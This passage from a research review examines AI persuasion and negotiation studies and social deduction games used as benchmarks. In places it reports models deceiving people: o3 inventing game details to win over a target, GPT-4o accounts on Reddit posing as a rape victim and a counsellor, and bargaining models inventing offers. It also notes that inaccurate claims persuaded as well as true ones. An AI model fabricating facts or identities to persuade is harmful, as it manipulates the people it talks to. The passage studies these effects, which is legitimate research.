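The human results are less impressive than the comparison with o3 makes them look. Some people won every game and others never won, so few players were close to the 29% average. People also did no better when the bot's mind was revealed, which would be odd if they were carefully planning around its beliefs. Moore and colleagues suggest that players struggled to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information, or did not read the instructions properly. The researchers also had to rerun the revealed version with people later because of an error, so the two human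 groups played under slightly different conditions.

### Against people

In the second experiment, Moore and colleagues replaced the bot with people. Each target received a set of values to act on ("You like safety and control of LLMs", for example) and could earn a bonus for choosing the proposal that best matched those values. In the third experiment, targets acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated with a survey beforehand. A persuader could then win by changing what the target cared about as well as what they knew.

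| Target | Persuader | Wins, mind hidden | Wins, mind revealed | Questions per hidden game | Facts per hidden game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Bot | People | 29% | 22% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| People, assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| People, assigned values | People | 34% | 35% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| People, own values | o3 | 43% | 94% | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| People, own values | People | 37% | 54% | 1.3 | 2.6 |

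o3 had lost almost every earlier hidden game, but it won about half when it played against people, while asking almost no questions. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in both revealed versions but not in either hidden version.

Moore and colleagues then worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. Neither o3 nor the human persuaders were winning mainly by picking the right facts. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of human targets and would have persuaded the bot 2% of the time, compared with 34% and 2% for human persuaders. In the revealed games, the figures were 66% and 17% for o3, and 35% and 0% for human persuaders. When targets used their own values, the figures for hidden and revealed games combined were 66% and 12% for o3, and 45% and 4% for human persuaders.

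This does not mean the targets were fooled. With assigned values, they chose what the bot would have chosen in 61% of games. In another 20% they chose differently, but their choice was equally good on what they knew. In the remaining 19% their choice was better for them, judged by all nine facts. The bot's choice was never the better one. Part of the difference comes from ties. In the AI policy example, a target who learns only that A increases speed has no reason to prefer C to A and may as well agree with the persuader, whereas the bot sticks with C. A is also better than C for that target when all the facts are counted, so a target who guesses that the persuader knows more and follows the recommendation ends up better off. The instructions encouraged this by telling targets to listen to the other player.

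People also volunteer what they value, for example by asking which plan is best for the environment. But Moore and colleagues point out that this cannot be the whole explanation, because a persuader who used these hints to pick the right facts would have convinced the bot as well.

o3 also invented details. In one game about ocean energy, a target acting on their own values asked how proposal B would help marine life. o3 described light moorings, slow turbines that spare the fish, and a fund for restoring kelp and coral. None of this is in the game, which specifies only that a proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on an attribute. The target chose B.

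Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding people with information, but their supplementary analysis gives this little support. The number of facts disclosed did not predict success in either experiment with people. In the experiment with assigned values, longer messages were associated with less success once the analysis controlled for who was persuading. The effects of message length and persuader are hard to separate because o3's messages were about three times as long as people's, but something other than volume probably helped o3.

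### How much the exclusions matter

Moore and colleagues excluded games in which the proposal the target chose before the conversation did not fit the target's assigned or estimated values, because it was unclear what the persuader had to change. This removed 182 of 366 completed games with assigned values and 224 of 370 with targets' own values. In the last experiment, o3's 43% comes from 23 games and its 94% from 18, so one more loss would have lowered the 94% by more than five percentage points.

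The persuader could not have caused these exclusions, since they depend on a choice made before the first message. But they ranged from 39% of games in one group to 78% in another, and the remaining targets may have been unusual. When Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back in, o3's improvement from 43% to 94% was no longer statistically significant. o3 still led human persuaders in the revealed versions, and with targets' own values it now also had a significant lead in the hidden version. The finding that o3 can persuade people without asking them much is therefore fairly robust, but the finding that it benefits more than people do from seeing the target's mental state is well established only for games against the bot.

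Errors by the labelling model are a smaller worry. A person checked 74 of the 9,088 messages and found that GPT-4o had missed 8 of 34 that disclosed facts and 3 of 17 that asked questions. In the first experiment, each miss would have kept a fact from the bot or left a question unanswered. Missed disclosures would also lead to underestimates of how often the bot would have agreed. If each necessary fact had a 24% chance of being overlooked, the true rate might be nearly twice the estimate, but twice 2% is still far below 51%. People also faced the same labelling model, and they won 29% of their hidden games against the bot.

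### A missing model of minds or a failure to ask

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning theory of mind and persuaded people without it. They propose that people use a causal model of the target, while o3 relies on associations, such as which arguments usually go with a topic. They concede that the results fit other explanations, including weak planning over several steps, poor tracking of what o3 does and does not know, and trouble with an unnaturally uncooperative partner.

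The 2025 experiments help to separate these. Moore and colleagues tried four variants of the hidden game on o1-preview, which had won about 20% of standard games. Hinting that it might want to ask about preferences led to more questions but no more wins. It won 60% of games after seeing an example of a successful one, and 80% when it had to choose on each turn between asking and disclosing, about as many as in the revealed version. So o1-preview could use the answers to its questions, but in the standard game it did not habitually get them before disclosing facts. The forced choice may also have helped partly by stopping it from giving away facts in the same message as a question.

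In the fourth variant, the instructions described the other party as an automated system and avoided words such as "think" and "believe". Moore and colleagues report that this change did not increase success. It might have helped if o1-preview's difficulty were specifically with minds, so the result is weak evidence of a general problem with gathering hidden information. However, each variant had only 20 games, and models without extended reasoning did not improve in any variant, even when they asked all the right questions.

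Moore and colleagues would reply that knowing when to ask is part of having a theory of mind, since a persuader with a model of the target would notice what that model was missing. That is a reasonable use of the term. The hidden game is good evidence that o3 did not do this unprompted, but weaker evidence about what o3 can represent. The rule given earlier wins every game once the values are known, so neither o3's 65% in the revealed version nor people's 29% in the hidden one proves that a causal model was used.

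The bot's uncooperativeness only partly explains why models ask so few questions. A model trained mostly on helpful conversation may expect its partner to volunteer information, but people expect this too, and some of them adjusted. Models also ask few questions in more natural settings. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) studied bargaining conversations and found that active listening and probing made up 30% of the strategies people used, but less than 5% of those used by each model tested, including GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. Some models also invented alternative offers to strengthen their position.

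No one appears to have published runs of the hidden-preference game on a model newer than o3, which is now well behind the best models. In the experiment by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5 succeeded at planting beliefs by moving objects and characters, which suggests that newer models may be better at this kind of planning. However, its results depended on the context more than people's did, and the task did not require it to find out what anyone wanted. It is still unknown whether newer models would ask questions before arguing, but running the game with the bot would be an easy way to find out.

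### Knowing what the other side wants

o3's results in the revealed version might suggest that a model will use information about its counterpart well once it has it. Negotiation experiments by Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, suggest otherwise. They had copies of Qwen3-235B buy and sell a car, and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. The two sides had to agree on ten terms, such as price, colour and warranty, and each had its own private weights for how much the terms mattered. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. There were 100 negotiations for each arrangement.

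An informed seller should concede what matters only to the buyer and demand a higher price in return. But when only the seller was informed, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side was informed. The models' written reasoning shows that they understood the list and identified the other side's priorities early and accurately, but then simply accommodated them.

Cosentino and colleagues measured this turn by turn with two quantities:

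concession = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

own gain = average of sign(θ) × Δ

In both formulas, Δ is the change in what the agent offers on one term. In the first, *d* is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent believes the other side wants, and the sum runs over the terms that the agent's reasoning mentions. In the second, θ is the agent's own weight, and the average covers its most important terms. A good trade makes both quantities positive. The agents often conceded without a matching gain, and the informed side was frequently the one that got too little in return. Final agreements followed the first price mentioned much more closely than they followed the weights.

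The final agreements were no more efficient when each agent had to write down, before every offer, what it would give and what it would ask for. The individual offers looked more strategic, but the agents did not hold out over several turns for what they wanted in return.

The task probably explains part of the difference from o3's success. The revealed persuasion game is a puzzle with a fixed solution, and the bot never pushes back or asks for anything, whereas in a negotiation the value of a concession depends on what the other side does next. The models also differ, so we can't conclude from the comparison that o3 would have bargained equally badly.

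### Agendas and explicit belief tracking

StrategicBench, a set of 30 negotiation tasks based on teaching materials from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, tests whether models change strategy when their current one is not working. *Hierarchical Agenda Reasoning for Strategic Multi-Turn Dialogue Agents*, which introduces the benchmark, reports that reasoning models do better than models trained only to follow instructions but do not revise their strategy in response to the opponent. It attributes this to training that rewards cooperative instruction-following. Similarly, in its game on AI policy, o3 kept recommending A after learning that its main arguments had counted against it.

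The proposed remedy, hierarchical agenda reasoning, separates what the agent wants from how it is trying to get it. The agent keeps a lasting record of its goals and uses that record to choose tactics and replace ones that fail. For example, a seller might want at least $20,000 for a car and start by citing market prices. If the buyer isn't persuaded, the seller can offer a warranty without lowering the minimum. An agent with only one plan may keep citing market prices or give up on the $20,000.

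The method led to more agreements and better outcomes than instruction-tuned models and other prompting methods, and human judges rated its conversations more highly. The better outcomes matter most, because an agent can reach more agreements just by conceding more. But the gains could come from remembering the goal rather than from understanding the opponent better. Testing this would require comparing the full method with a version that keeps the goals but gets no information about how the opponent responded to each tactic.

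Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, try to build belief tracking into the persuader. Their system works backward from what the target says, inferring first the target's intention, then the desire behind it, then the beliefs behind both. It then chooses a persuasive strategy. Desire is scored as −1 (opposed), 0 (hesitant) or 1 (willing). Beliefs are short statements for or against the proposal, such as "uncertain about the benefit of the activity". The nine strategies include giving an example, appealing to logic and asking about the target's concerns.

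To build and test the system, Ma and colleagues had language models label 504 existing persuasive dialogues and people correct the labels. A worry that the target raises stays on the list until someone deals with it, even if the target does not mention it again. A persuader who used the list would know which objection still needed an answer.

The system also draws on earlier examples when making each inference. With this system, the small open model Qwen3-8B beat GPT-5 by 1.2% at predicting desires, 22.8% at predicting beliefs and 17.0% at predicting strategies. The scores measure how well predictions matched labels on past conversations. The strategy counted as correct is the one the original persuader used, whether or not it was a good choice. Some of the advantage may also come from learning the labelling conventions, such as the rule about unresolved worries, which GPT-5 would not be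 expected to follow. The hidden-preference game would be a harder test, because the system would have to get the information before labelling it.

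## What persuading real people does and does not show

In the hidden-preference persuasion game, o3 often persuaded human targets while asking them almost nothing, but some of those results came from only about twenty games. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran much larger trials, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets. They preregistered all four experiments, which left less room to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

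### Models against debaters and canvassers

The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. Experts could research the issues beforehand and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

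In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten positions on British policy. Targets rated their attitude on three scales from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. A persuader's effect is the difference between its targets' final attitudes and the control group's, adjusted for initial attitudes. The researchers didn't tell targets whether they were typing to a person or a model. Targets could stop after two turns, but a typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

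In the first two experiments, the models moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points, 6.0 more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Coached debaters still trailed the models by 4.1 points. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points, 5.9 less than the models.

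The debaters also differed very little in persuasiveness, with an estimated spread of zero in their individual effects. Across all the groups of human persuaders in the first two experiments, the spread was only 0.7 points. Each debater had only about 18 conversations, so the analysis could have missed modest differences. Still, if success depended heavily on reading the listener, some debaters would probably have stood out.

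### The donation experiment

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Targets talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p.

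Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio compares the increases in donations, not the total amounts given. The canvassers' increase is uncertain, with a 95% range from 1.5p to 11.6p, but the difference of 14.7p between the two increases is better established. Most of that difference came from larger gifts. Claude persuaded six more people in every hundred to give something, and its donors gave 12.9p more on average. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published by the research group Forethought, objects that decisions about a fraction of a pound may not generalise to ordinary donations. That seems right, especially as the money was a bonus people had only just received.

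Another reason not to treat the result as a measure of strategic skill is that the researchers chose the strategies. They told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and in the other three experiments they told every model to persuade by providing information. They picked both strategies because earlier experiments on large numbers of people had found them effective. The models carried out these strategies very well, but the trials don't show whether the models would have chosen them on their own, or noticed when a particular listener needed a different one.

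The targets' impressions are also weak evidence about technique. Targets rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven methods in the questionnaire, including ones the instructions did not mention, such as making people anticipate regret. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who felt convinced may have given high marks for everything.

### Limiting the models to human speed and length

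The models replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the models and shortened their replies to roughly match the debaters in the first.

Imposing the delay was easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore corrected the average from day to day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of conversations already collected, the next target length is

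ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Suppose the goal is an average of 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations. The target for the rest is then (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words. The method matches only average length, so individual messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted models |
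|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted models | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Restricted models | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |

When both sides could say the same amount, the restricted models and the coached debaters were practically tied. If the models had been much better at working out what would persuade each listener, they should have kept some advantage. A tie with coached champions is still a strong performance, and it is compatible with the models being about as good as the debaters at choosing what to say.

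Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage came from making more factual claims. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, people trailed the unrestricted models by only 0.9 points, which was within the margin of error. The restriction also lowered targets' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned, each by about 12 points. It lowered their ratings of how well understood they felt by less than 7 points.

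The evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker than the evidence that speed and length matter. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the restriction, but not the number of claims. A target who is already being persuaded may keep talking and so hear more claims. Longer messages also leave more room to answer each of a target's objections, which is a form of tailoring. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

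The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and how strongly targets suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

### Volume as a substitute for knowing the listener

A persuader who can make many arguments has less need to find out what the listener cares about. Suppose there are 40 possible arguments and only one would move a particular listener. A persuader who makes 12 of them at random has a 30% chance of including the right one, and one who makes 37 has a 92.5% chance. A persuader who first asks a good question might need only one. The greater chance of including the right argument is one of three explanations that Hackenburg and colleagues consider. The others are that every claim adds a little, or that people take a large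 number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Their data cannot distinguish between the three, and none of them requires the persuader to predict how the listener will respond.

The approach works only if irrelevant arguments do little harm. They seem to do less harm in an ordinary political conversation than wrong facts do in the hidden-preference game, so a model could do very well in the conversation and badly in the game with no change in its ability to model people.

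In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These listener-focused conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. However, the persuaders chose their own methods and may have turned to stories and questions when facts were not working.

An earlier set of experiments avoids that problem by assigning the methods at random. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Models instructed to provide information were 2.3 points more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two more personal approaches did worse than this basic instruction: moral reframing, which puts the case in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies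 on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Giving models personal information about the listener, or training them to use it, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one point.

The same experiments included a step that resembles planning. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the persuader generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for two open models, but only about 0.6 for models that large AI companies had already trained extensively. A persuader with planning theory of mind would also compare messages before sending one, but here the predictions came from statistical patterns in what had moved people before. The selected replies from the open models also contained more claims.

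### The debate study by Salvi and colleagues

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is widely associated with the opposite conclusion, that personal information makes a model much more persuasive. In the study, 900 Americans debated topics such as school uniforms for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents were given the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they were debating. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

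When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in an ordinary debate between two people. A participant with a 25% chance of reaching a given level of agreement against a person would have about a 38% chance against GPT-4. Salvi and colleagues also express the result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 / 2.812). That figure excludes cases where the two were equally persuasive, so it does not mean that GPT-4 changed 64.4% of people's minds.

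Without the personal facts, GPT-4's estimated advantage over people was 22%, which was not statistically significant. People who received the facts did no better than people who did not. For GPT-4, the corrected estimate of the facts' effect is a 49% increase in the odds, with a 95% range from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase, which is also not significant (p = 0.07). The original article reported this effect as significant because of a calculation error, which Salvi and colleagues fixed in *Author Correction* (2026). The study therefore shows that GPT-4 with the personal facts was more persuasive than human debaters, but not that the facts were the reason.

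After the correction, the results are fairly consistent. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote longer texts. Without an advantage in length or any personal information, GPT-4 did not clearly beat ordinary people. The restricted models had a similar result, although they tied with much stronger opponents.

Personal information could also matter more when messages are short, because a persuader with room for thirty arguments can include the right one without knowing anything about the reader. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the personal information changed which issues GPT-4 raised, since its writing style stayed about the same. But this is still a guess, and the much larger 2025 experiments provide stronger evidence that personal information usually adds little.

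Both studies tested the effect of personal information that researchers gave the model. A persuader given no such information can still learn from what the target says. There is some evidence that conversation helps. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from one. But a conversation also contains more information than a short message. Researchers could separate the effect of responding to the listener from the effect of added information by showing the replies written for one target to a second target, who has the same starting opinion but raises different objections. Both targets would receive the same information, so any difference in persuasion would come from responding to the listener.

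### Paid participants and people who can walk away

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that studies like these make persuasion unusually easy. Participants volunteer their attention, read long messages, and may not hold their opinions very strongly. Outside a study, most people would ignore the first message. He cites a campaign that used chatbots to send text messages, in which 1.7% of the people contacted replied. If those who replied moved 13.9 points, as Hackenburg's targets did, the average effect per person contacted would be about a quarter of a point (0.017 × 13.9).

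Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, also separate receiving a message from accepting it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also considers getting attention the harder part. Despite the experiments, Linch rates current AI between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion, because its visible influence on the world seems so small. But his definition of persuasion is broad and includes building relationships and shaping what large groups pay attention to, which a 14-minute conversation was not meant to test.

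The best reply to these arguments is that they are mostly about starting a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with experts under the same conditions, so an attentive audience helped both. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two turns without losing their fixed payment, but they stayed for seven on average. Even in Tadepalli's example, 10–20% of those who replied remained engaged for an hour or more. Some persuaders already have the other party's attention, as in a negotiation or when someone asks an assistant for advice.

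Some evidence also comes from people who were unpaid and did not know they were in an experiment. Linch describes a trial on Reddit's "Change My View" forum in which accounts run by GPT-4o apparently changed more minds than 98% of users. The accounts invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and the researchers dropped the study after a backlash. People go to that forum to have their views challenged, so the trial provides little evidence about those who would rather not listen.

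The follow-up to the 2026 experiments partly supports both sides. Five to ten months later, the models' effect among the people who responded had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The models' remaining effect makes it unlikely that targets were only being polite. But it is small, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one.

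The reply is convincing for cases where someone is already listening, but the models' advantage depended on messages of nearly 300 words. Where people will read only a sentence or two, the restricted models are probably a better guide, and they only tied with coached debaters. The trials also gave every persuader a willing listener. A door-to-door canvasser has to guess what will keep a particular stranger from closing the door, and may get only one sentence. That task would test anticipation more directly, because the persuader cannot make up for a bad guess by saying more.

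## How a social deduction game becomes a test

In the persuasion trials, each target talked to only one persuader. In a social deduction game, the listeners know that some speakers are lying, can question one another, and vote on whom to remove. An agent has to deal with several other players at once and consider what each believes about the agent. How well a game tests this depends on its rules and on its harness, the software that shows each agent what it may see, collects messages and moves, and applies the rules.

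### One night and one day of Werewolf

Werewolf and Mafia are the same game with different names for the killers. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-agent version that runs on Kaggle, Google's data-science site. The harness secretly picks two werewolves, a Seer who can learn about one player each night, a Doctor who can protect one each night, and four villagers with no special powers. The werewolves know each other, and everyone else knows only their own role.

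Suppose Ben and Carla are the werewolves, Ana is the Seer and Dev is the Doctor. On the first night, Ben and Carla choose to kill Grace, a villager. Ana checks Ben and learns that he is a werewolf. Dev protects Hugo, so Grace dies. In the morning everyone learns that Grace is dead, but not who chose her, whom Ana checked or whom Dev protected.

The harness stores each of these events in a single log, with a rule about who may see that event. When an agent has to act, the harness sends it every entry it may see, in order, and a description of the current task. The agent writes its reasoning and then its message or move. The other players see the message but not the reasoning.

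Ana must now decide whether to announce that Ben is a werewolf. If she does, the others have only her word for it, and Ben can answer that he is the real Seer and has found her to be a werewolf. The werewolves will also know whom to kill next. If she keeps quiet, she may live to check someone else, but the village may vote out an innocent player in the meantime. After the discussion everyone votes, the harness removes the player the majority chose, and night falls again. The village wins if it removes both werewolves. In most versions the werewolves win once they make up half of the surviving players.

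*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) sorts these moves into secret actions, discussion and votes. The agent picks from a short list of players for secret actions and votes, but can write anything in the discussion.

### The game as a formal model

*MINDGAMES* uses the same formal model for every game in its arena. The table applies it to the first night of Secret Mafia, which has two mafia members, a doctor, a detective and two ordinary villagers. The details come from the opening screen shown to Player 5, a mafia member.

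| Part of the model | Meaning | First night of Secret Mafia |
|---|---|---|
| State, *s* | Everything the simulator keeps track of | All six roles, who is alive, and the fact that it is night |
| Observation, Ω(*s*) | The text that one player sees | Player 5 sees its own role, its partner (Player 2) and the possible victims |
| Active players, I(*s*) | Who must act now | The mafia |
| Legal actions, Ā(*s*) | The replies the simulator accepts | The number of Player 0, 1, 3 or 4 |
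| Transition, T | How the replies change the state | The chosen player dies unless the doctor protects them |
| Final reward, R | Each player's score at the end | +1 for the mafia if they equal or outnumber the villagers, or +1 for the villagers if they remove both mafia members |

During the day, agents can send any text as a message. A message changes what the other agents observe, but not who is alive or what role anyone has, so it can affect the final reward only through what those agents say and do afterwards. Ana's accusation is worthless if nobody believes her, whereas a strong chess move improves a player's position whatever the opponent thinks of it. Anticipating the others' reactions should therefore help more in Werewolf than in a game like chess.

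### What other games add

In Werewolf, villagers without special powers have little evidence except what people say and how they vote. Avalon players have more. *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai et al., 2023) describes how players take turns as leader and propose a team for each of up to five missions. Everyone votes publicly on the team, and if a majority approves, each member secretly chooses "pass" or "fail". Usually a single "fail" is enough for the mission to fail. The good side needs three successful missions to win, and the evil side needs three failures. Players can therefore check what someone says against a record of which teams that person proposed and approved.

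The missions provide hard evidence too. Suppose two of five players are evil, and a good player stays behind while a team of two fails its mission. The good player knows that the evil pair is one of six possible pairs among the other four players. The failure rules out the pair who also stayed behind. If the five remaining pairs are equally likely, the probability of being evil rises from 1/2 to 3/5 for each team member and falls to 2/5 for each of the other two.

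Avalon also has a good player called Merlin, who knows which players are evil. If the good side wins three missions, an evil player called the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and a correct guess wins the game for evil. So Merlin has to help the good side without appearing to know too much. Light and colleagues give the example of a Merlin who analyses the voting record so accurately that the Assassin identifies him. Other good players may pretend to have secret knowledge so that the Assassin picks them instead.

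In the board game Secret Hitler, the evidence about who is a fascist is ambiguous by design. An elected president draws three policies from a deck of six liberal and eleven fascist ones, discards one and hands the other two to a chancellor, who enacts one of them. If the chancellor enacts a fascist policy, one of them may be a fascist, or they may have had no choice. With a full deck, the chance of drawing three fascist policies is (11/17) × (10/16) × (9/15), or about 24%. The president can also lie about the draw. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) uses a simplified version in which five players in similar hidden factions vote on candidates for president, and the fascists win if their leader is elected within ten rounds.

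Among Us adds physical evidence. Crew members walk around a spaceship doing tasks while impostors try to kill them unobserved, and the players hold a meeting when someone finds a body. An impostor's alibi may contradict what another player saw. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) ran 1,100 such games between language model agents. In *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), a text game with a similar structure, players search a locked house for a key while one of them kills the others, and the survivors talk and vote after each murder.

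In Blood on the Clocktower, even an honest player can have false information. The person running the game may mislead players whose characters are drunk or poisoned, and those players do not know it. Two players who report conflicting results may therefore both be honest, whereas in Werewolf at least one of them would be lying.

Word-impostor games reduce the evidence to a single clue from each player per round. In Undercover, most players receive one word, such as "coffee", and the rest receive a related one, such as "tea". Everyone describes their word and then votes. *CoMet* (2025) gives agents a word but not their side, so they must work out which side they are on from the others' descriptions. "People drink it in the morning" fits both words, so it doesn't reveal which one the speaker has, but it sounds evasive if everyone else has been more specific. "It comes from beans" convinces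 the other coffee players that the speaker shares their word, but it also reveals the majority's word to a tea player.

### The informed minority and the uninformed majority

The two sides of Werewolf need different abilities. A werewolf knows who is on which side but must act as though it doesn't, so it has to keep track of what an innocent player in its place would know and suspect. If it never shows any doubt about a fellow werewolf, someone may notice. A villager has to infer the roles from what people say and how they vote, then persuade others who have no particular reason to trust it. The Seer in Werewolf and Merlin in Avalon must share what they know without making themselves targets.

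An agent that plays only one side may therefore show only half of the skill. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, says Google DeepMind is interested in Werewolf partly because the game tests both whether a model can detect manipulation and whether it can manipulate. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SocialGym*, rate each model separately on the two sides of six hidden-role games. In The Resistance, which is Avalon without Merlin, GPT-5-mini was the best of ten models on the majority side but only average as a spy.

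In some games, the majority has better information than the minority. In Chameleon, one of the six games, everyone except the chameleon knows a secret word. The other players must show one another that they know the word without revealing it, and the chameleon must work out the word from their clues. Spyfall works similarly with a secret location. A high score for the minority therefore reflects skill at hiding knowledge in Werewolf but at hiding ignorance in Chameleon.

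### How often the village wins by chance

A village that votes at random will sometimes win. To calculate how often, suppose there are no special roles and the game starts by day with one werewolf and four villagers. The first vote removes the werewolf with probability 1/5. Otherwise it removes a villager, the werewolf kills another at night, and three players remain. The second vote succeeds with probability 1/3, and if it fails, the werewolf faces a single villager and wins. The village's chance is

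1/5 + (4/5) × (1/3) = 7/15, or about 47%

Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, gives a general formula. Let *v*(*n*, *m*) be the village's chance at the start of a day with *n* players alive, *m* of them werewolves. Each day and night removes two players, so

*v*(*n*, *m*) = (*m*/*n*) × *v*(*n* − 2, *m* − 1) + ((*n* − *m*)/*n*) × *v*(*n* − 2, *m*)

where *v* is 1 if no werewolves are left and 0 if they make up at least half of the players. With two werewolves and five villagers, the first vote removes a werewolf with probability 2/7. After the night, one werewolf and four villagers remain, which is the case above. With probability 5/7 the vote removes a villager, and after the night two werewolves face three villagers. The village must then get both remaining votes right, with probability (2/5) × (1/3) = 2/15. Altogether,

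*v*(7, 2) = (2/7) × (7/15) + (5/7) × (2/15) = 8/35, or about 23%

A village that wins 30% of its games would therefore be doing worse than chance in the smaller game and better than chance in the larger one. Small changes in the rules also matter:

| Set-up, with no special roles | Village wins by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 werewolf, 4 villagers, starting by day | 47% |
| 2 werewolves, 5 villagers, starting by day | 23% |
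| 2 werewolves, 5 villagers, starting at night; werewolves win with half of the players | 8% |
| 2 werewolves, 5 villagers, starting at night; werewolves need more than half | 38% |
| 2 werewolves, 4 villagers, starting at night; werewolves win with half of the players | 13% |

If the game starts at night, the village loses a player before its first vote. The number of voters also becomes even, so the village's chances depend heavily on what happens when the two sides are equal in number. Migdał points out that adding citizens can help the mafia. If the mafia needs more than half of the players to win, a lone mafia member among four players wins 37.5% of the time. With five more citizens, this rises to about 41%, because the total is now odd.

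The last row of the table has the same numbers as Secret Mafia. *MINDGAMES* reports that agents win more often as mafia than in the other roles, which one would expect even if no player had any skill. Doctors and detectives raise the village's chances by an amount that depends on how they act, so a simulation is more practical than a formula. He et al. measured how far each of their games favours one side by having every player move at random.

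Random voting is also a sensible strategy. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, prove that citizens without detectives can do no better than this against a perfect mafia, provided that everyone can announce a number at the same moment. Each player announces a random number, the total determines whom to remove, and all the citizens vote for that player. No other strategy works better because mafia members can copy whatever an innocent player would do until they have a majority. A village without special roles that regularly beats the chance rate must therefore have opponents who give themselves away, and one that regularly falls below it would have done better to vote at random.

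A detective changes this because a detective's knowledge does not depend on anyone's mistakes. Braverman and colleagues show that without a detective, the sides are evenly matched when the mafia's size is proportional to the square root of the number of players, so four times as many players would need only twice as many mafia members. With even one detective, the mafia has to grow in proportion to the number of players to keep the sides even. Their proof for this case lets players vote anonymously and send each other secure private messages, which the harnesses described here do not offer to the village.

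Studies are therefore hard to compare even when they all call the game Werewolf. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Survival*, collected more than 80 games from a single television programme and found 15 variants of the rules.

### Choices that can change the result

Two harnesses with the same rules can produce different results if they differ in speaking order or voting method. The last player to speak before a vote can respond to everyone without being answered. In *AvalonBench* the leader speaks first and last in each discussion, which probably helps the leader's proposals. If players vote one after another, a werewolf can wait to see where the majority is going and join it. Simultaneous voting prevents this. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues made both the discussion order and the voting method swappable, so researchers can measure such effects by running the same agents under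 different settings.

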